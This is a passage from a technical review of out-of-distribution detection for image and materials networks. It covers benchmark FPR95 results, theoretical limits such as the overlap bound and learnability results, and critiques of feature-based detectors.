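The benchmark's OOD images come from ImageNet's validation set. Some images in that set show objects outside the 1,000 classes, which the original annotators mislabelled. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images that earlier reviewers could not assign to any class. Their annotators confirmed 655 as OOD, found an object from one of the classes in 962, and excluded the remaining 980 as ambiguous.

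These images are difficult because people had already confused them with known classes. They also went through the same collection process as the familiar images, so a detector cannot rely on differences in source or file processing. The table shows the FPR95 of nine of the 21 detectors on four of the eight networks. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the other three were also trained on larger datasets.

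| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA-02 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 78.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| MaxLogit | 87.0% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 83.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 73.9% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 69.2% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
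| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 80.2% | 70.5% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

Even the best combination of network and detector accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. For every network, a Mahalanobis-type score was either the best detector or within 2.3 percentage points of the best. The plain Mahalanobis distance from 2018 was much less dependable. On DINOv3 it accepted 93.0% of the OOD images, hardly better than accepting 95% of all images at random. Normalising the features and subtracting the background distance reduced this to 64.4%.

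The choice of score mattered less on the strongest classifier, EVA-02, where the MSP was only 5.5 points behind the best detector. The choice of test mattered far more, since the best FPR95 for the same network was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% here.

Models that compare images with text, such as CLIP, detected OOD images much better when given the true names of the unknown objects. When Rozumnyi and colleagues added names of likely unknown objects, which a language model had suggested for each ImageNet class, the lowest FPR95 was about 51%. With the true names, it fell to 6.0%. The models' features therefore contained enough information to recognise most of the images as OOD, but the detectors lacked the correct names to compare the images with.

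### Materials instead of photographs

In some networks, the features lack the information needed to detect OOD inputs. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, November 2026) tested post-hoc detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index. These networks treat a crystal as a graph of connected atoms and output a number, so they have no softmax from which to compute MSP. The OOD materials differed from the training materials in composition or structure. For example, a network might be trained without oxides and then tested on them.

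The 15 detectors included the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, kernel density estimates and the residual part of ViM. Across 264 combinations of property, network and type of material, every detector had a median AUROC within one percentage point of 50%. The best, the cosine similarity to the nearest training example, averaged 53.1%.

To find out whether the detectors or the features were at fault, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features with the correct "ID" and "OOD" labels. A real detector has no such labels, so these classifiers only test whether the features contain the information needed to tell the two apart. For refractive index and one measure of stiffness, the classifiers averaged about 60% and came close to 100% in some cases, so the detectors had missed a usable signal. For the other three properties, they did no better than guessing, so a better post-hoc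 score on the same features would be unlikely to help. A network that predicts a material's resistance to compression may need only its density and the average stiffness of its bonds, and training does not reward it for keeping other information.

Poor detection was not always harmful. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network was at least as accurate on the OOD materials as on familiar ones, so a user would gain little by rejecting them. In the other 153, detection tended to improve as the predictions got worse. The cosine score's AUROC was about 18 percentage points higher for each doubling of the ratio of OOD error to ID error.

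## Can a detector be guaranteed to work?

The features of some of the materials networks lacked the information needed to recognise OOD inputs. This limit and several others follow from mathematics and apply to any score. Guarantees are possible only for one of the two kinds of error or for a restricted family of OOD inputs.

### Inputs with the same features

Suppose two images x and x′ produce the same penultimate-layer features, so that h(x) = h(x′). A detector that uses only those features computes some function g of them, and therefore

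$$s(x) = g(h(x)) = g(h(x')) = s(x').$$

If x is familiar and x′ is not, the detector misclassifies one of them, however complex g is. Logits are a function of the features, so the argument applies to the MSP, MaxLogit, the energy score, OpenMax, ReAct and ViM. It also applies to Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances in the last hidden layer.

The full Mahalanobis detector and the Gram-matrix method can still tell the two images apart if they differ in earlier layers, which both methods also use. ODIN can do so because it uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. For example, suppose a network takes two numbers and computes one feature, their product. The inputs (1, 4) and (2, 2) both give a feature of 4, but their gradients are (4, 1) and (2, 2). Adding 0.1 to each number gives features of 4.51 and 4.41, so the scores now differ. However, the familiar input won't necessarily get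 the better score.

Exact matches are probably rare among photographs, but near matches cause almost the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loss in networks trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite pictures or tissue samples. All the classes in such a dataset share a visual style, so style does not help separate them, and ordinary training does little to preserve it in the features. On six of eight datasets, the features varied in roughly as many directions as there were classes. The team proved that distance and logit scores become insensitive to a change of style if familiar and unfamiliar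 images both stay close to these few directions. They do not rule out that another score could detect such a change.

DINOv2, a large model trained on varied images without labels, had the opposite weakness. Its features gave an FPR95 of 1.09% on images from other domains but 81.21% on new classes from the same domain. Training a ResNet-50 with DINOv2 as a teacher lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 on other domains by an average of 12.87 percentage points.

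### The overlap bound

Another limit applies even to detectors that use every pixel. The total variation distance between the ID distribution P and the OOD distribution Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs:

$$d = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Let A be the set of inputs that a detector accepts. If it accepts at least 95% of ID inputs, then

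$$Q(A) \geq P(A) - d \geq 0.95 - d.$$

With d = 0.5, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs must also accept at least 45% of OOD inputs, even when both distributions are known exactly. For example, suppose ID inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A detector that accepts everything below 0.95 accepts 95% of the ID inputs and exactly 45% of the OOD inputs. The same reasoning limits the AUROC to ½ + d − d²/2, which is 87.5% here.

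For a detector that uses only features, d is the distance between the two feature distributions. This distance cannot exceed the distance between the image distributions, but it can be much smaller. If two sets of photographs do not overlap but their feature distributions are only 0.2 apart, every detector based on those features accepts at least 75% of the OOD images.

Developers can still guarantee the acceptance rate for familiar inputs. Suppose they compute scores for 999 fresh ID images and set the threshold at the 50th lowest. A new ID image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 50/1,000, or 5%. This guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, and doesn't limit the share of OOD inputs accepted. Similarly, OpenMax's theorem bounds the accepted region but not how many unknown images fall inside it.

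### When is detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm can approach the best available detector as it receives more ID training examples. The algorithm chooses from a set H of classifiers that assign each input to a known class or to "OOD". If a share α of test inputs is OOD, the risk of a classifier h is

$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

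where $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are its average losses on ID and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, given a set S of n labelled ID examples, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R^\alpha(\mathcal{A}(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R^\alpha(h)\right] \leq \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every α and every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. The definition compares the algorithm with the best classifier in H, which may itself be poor.

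A necessary condition for learnability is

$$\inf_{h} R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_{h} R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

In other words, a single classifier must come arbitrarily close to both the lowest possible ID loss and the lowest possible OOD loss. Overlap usually violates this condition. In the numerical example, accepting everything gives no ID errors and rejecting everything gives no OOD errors, so the right-hand side is zero. But with α = 0.5, every classifier is wrong on at least 25% of inputs. How best to classify inputs in the overlapping region depends on α, which the algorithm cannot learn from ID examples.

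Detection is therefore not learnable if all pairs of distributions are possible, except in the trivial case where H offers no choice about what to reject. Fang and colleagues also proved that, even if the distributions never overlap, detection is unlearnable when H has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), can reject any given input and sets no limit on how many inputs a classifier may accept.

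They found several settings in which learning is possible:

- **Finitely many inputs.** If the distributions do not overlap, a large enough neural network can learn to detect OOD inputs. For fully connected networks and for detectors based on the MSP or energy score, a finite input space is also necessary.
- **Finitely many ID distributions.** For bounded inputs, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can be nearly optimal for an ID distribution and for all the OOD distributions that may accompany it.
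- **Spread-out distributions.** The combined density of ID and OOD inputs stays between fixed positive limits, and H has limited complexity but contains a perfect classifier.
- **A gap between the distributions.** If every OOD input is more than some distance τ from every ID input, a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed, provided that the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region and the ID classes are learnable.

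Digital images meet the finiteness condition in the first setting, but a CIFAR-sized image has 256³⁰⁷² possible values, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, so a guarantee that relies on this condition has little bearing on training with 50,000 images. The gap condition corresponds to far-OOD detection. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues left the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question. A later version of their work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the framework to the metrics that papers commonly report.

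### How many examples would a guarantee need?

The 2022 definition requires one error bound ε(n) to hold for every permitted distribution. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call this uniform learnability. They also study a weaker, non-uniform version in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution.

Their detector for ID and OOD inputs separated by a gap τ accepts everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, because none lies that close. It may reject many ID inputs, but it accepts more of them as the training set grows. If the ID region can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough for every case, so detection is learnable only non-uniformly. Detection becomes uniformly learnable if the region's size has a known limit.

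Detection is still possible without a gap if there is a limit on how abruptly the ID or OOD density can change. A smooth OOD density that is zero at a familiar input stays low nearby, so small balls around training examples contain few OOD inputs. This result covers some near-OOD cases, but the algorithm requires the limit in advance.

If the only assumption is that the distributions do not overlap, even non-uniform learning is impossible. A finite training set is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and an input that is in-distribution under one pair may be OOD under another. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that no algorithm can have an expected error below α(1 − α) for all such pairs, which is 25% if half the inputs are OOD. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning whenever H contains a perfect classifier.

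Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than the worst-case theory predicts because real datasets and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. The gap helps only if it exists in the space where the detector measures distance. Cats and dogs may be separate in pixel space, but a feature-based detector cannot use that separation if the network maps them to the same features.

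### The "wrong questions" critique

The theory leaves open whether the usual scores measure the right quantity, and Li and colleagues argue that they do not. Feature distance measures whether an image's features are unusual, and softmax scores measure whether the network is unsure of the label. Neither is the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

They used a small network trained on cars and trucks to illustrate how confidence scores fail. Its confidence scores for dogs overlapped completely with its scores for real trucks. Large networks had the same problem, with the MSP's FPR95 averaging 66.5% across 14 models and three OOD datasets. For the second set of sentence pairs given to their language model, their table lists an FPR95 of 82.6% to 88.4%, which is lower than the figure in their text.

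To find out why feature distances fail, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled ID and OOD features. They used its error on new images to estimate the lowest error any feature-based detector could achieve. A linear classifier can miss a curved boundary, so this estimate may be too high.

They then gave the Mahalanobis distance a different advantage by using OOD images to choose between 32 and 256 principal components and discarding the other directions. For four ImageNet networks tested on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K, this raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist, so a user without OOD examples would not know which directions to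 keep.

Li and colleagues argue that density models have the same problem, because p(x) alone does not determine the probability that x is OOD. In their one-dimensional example, ID inputs come from a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD inputs from one centred at 2, both with a variance of 1. The correct density model gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. Moving its centre far to the left makes it a poor model of the data but raises the AUROC to about 92.1%, because it then assigns higher density to smaller numbers. If the OOD inputs were centred at −2, the same change would lower the AUROC to far below 50%.

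### Do larger models, outliers or hybrids solve the problem?

Detection improved with larger models. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP's FPR95 fell from 77.4% for a ResNet-50 to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model, and MaxLogit's fell from 80.4% to 44.8%. However, the oracle still had more than 5% error on the largest model's features, and the best of six ordinary detectors consistently did worse than the oracle. Some of the benefit of pretraining may come from having seen the test classes, because Li and colleagues found a sharp improvement in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the dataset ImageNet-OOD was drawn from.

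Training on outliers improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST digits. It also lowered classification accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the known classes, such as blurred ones. A network trained to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can therefore get worse at handling harmless changes.

Even with an explicit OOD class, detection still depended on which outliers were chosen for training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "OOD". It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which more closely resembled a known class.

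Hybrid methods also gave inconsistent gains. Adding normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat simpler methods. Combining scores can help when their errors differ, but not when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs have indistinguishable features.

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can remove, is an unreliable way to detect OOD images. With unlimited ID data, a Bayesian classifier would become certain of its weights, although unfamiliar images would still exist. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

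### What can a detector do without a general guarantee?

Part of the critique is that a classifier may never learn the features needed to recognise a new class. This is true of some networks, but others contain useful information that detectors do not use. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) recorded how networks' internal representations changed when parts of them were switched off. In 19 tests, a linear classifier trained with ID and OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs of 87% to 100%. No detector fitted without OOD labels matched this performance.

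In the same study, a detector for scanned documents appeared to fail on memos, with an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, because the supposedly unknown memos were in its training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

Li and colleagues' claim that nobody can reliably choose the best features without OOD data is harder to answer, but ID data can still help guide the choice. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reconstructed features from the directions in which the training features vary most, without using OOD images. This broadly improved detectors on convolutional networks, and a version specific to the predicted class helped on vision transformers. High-variance directions cannot be the best choice for every OOD input, since low-variance directions were the most useful for detecting house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment.

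The difference between label uncertainty and being OOD matters less when a detector is meant to catch errors, as in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) accordingly distinguish detecting new classes from detecting failures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* also favours judging detectors by the errors they catch, and warns that excellent OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

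A detector can still work on a restricted family of changes, even without a universal guarantee. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* proposes using detectors for subtle changes that make the network less accurate without changing the correct answer. In a case study of software that outlines polyps in medical images, adding detectors reduced the expected cost per patient by more than 40%.

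That proposal assumes that detectors measure how well the training data support an input, and that a network needs this support to predict reliably. The first assumption can fail for detectors based on features, because they miss any differences that the features don't preserve. Some of the materials networks are exceptions to the second, since they remained accurate on OOD inputs. A hospital that expects a change of equipment can check both assumptions before it relies on a detector. It can collect images from the new equipment and measure whether the network predicts worse on those with low scores.
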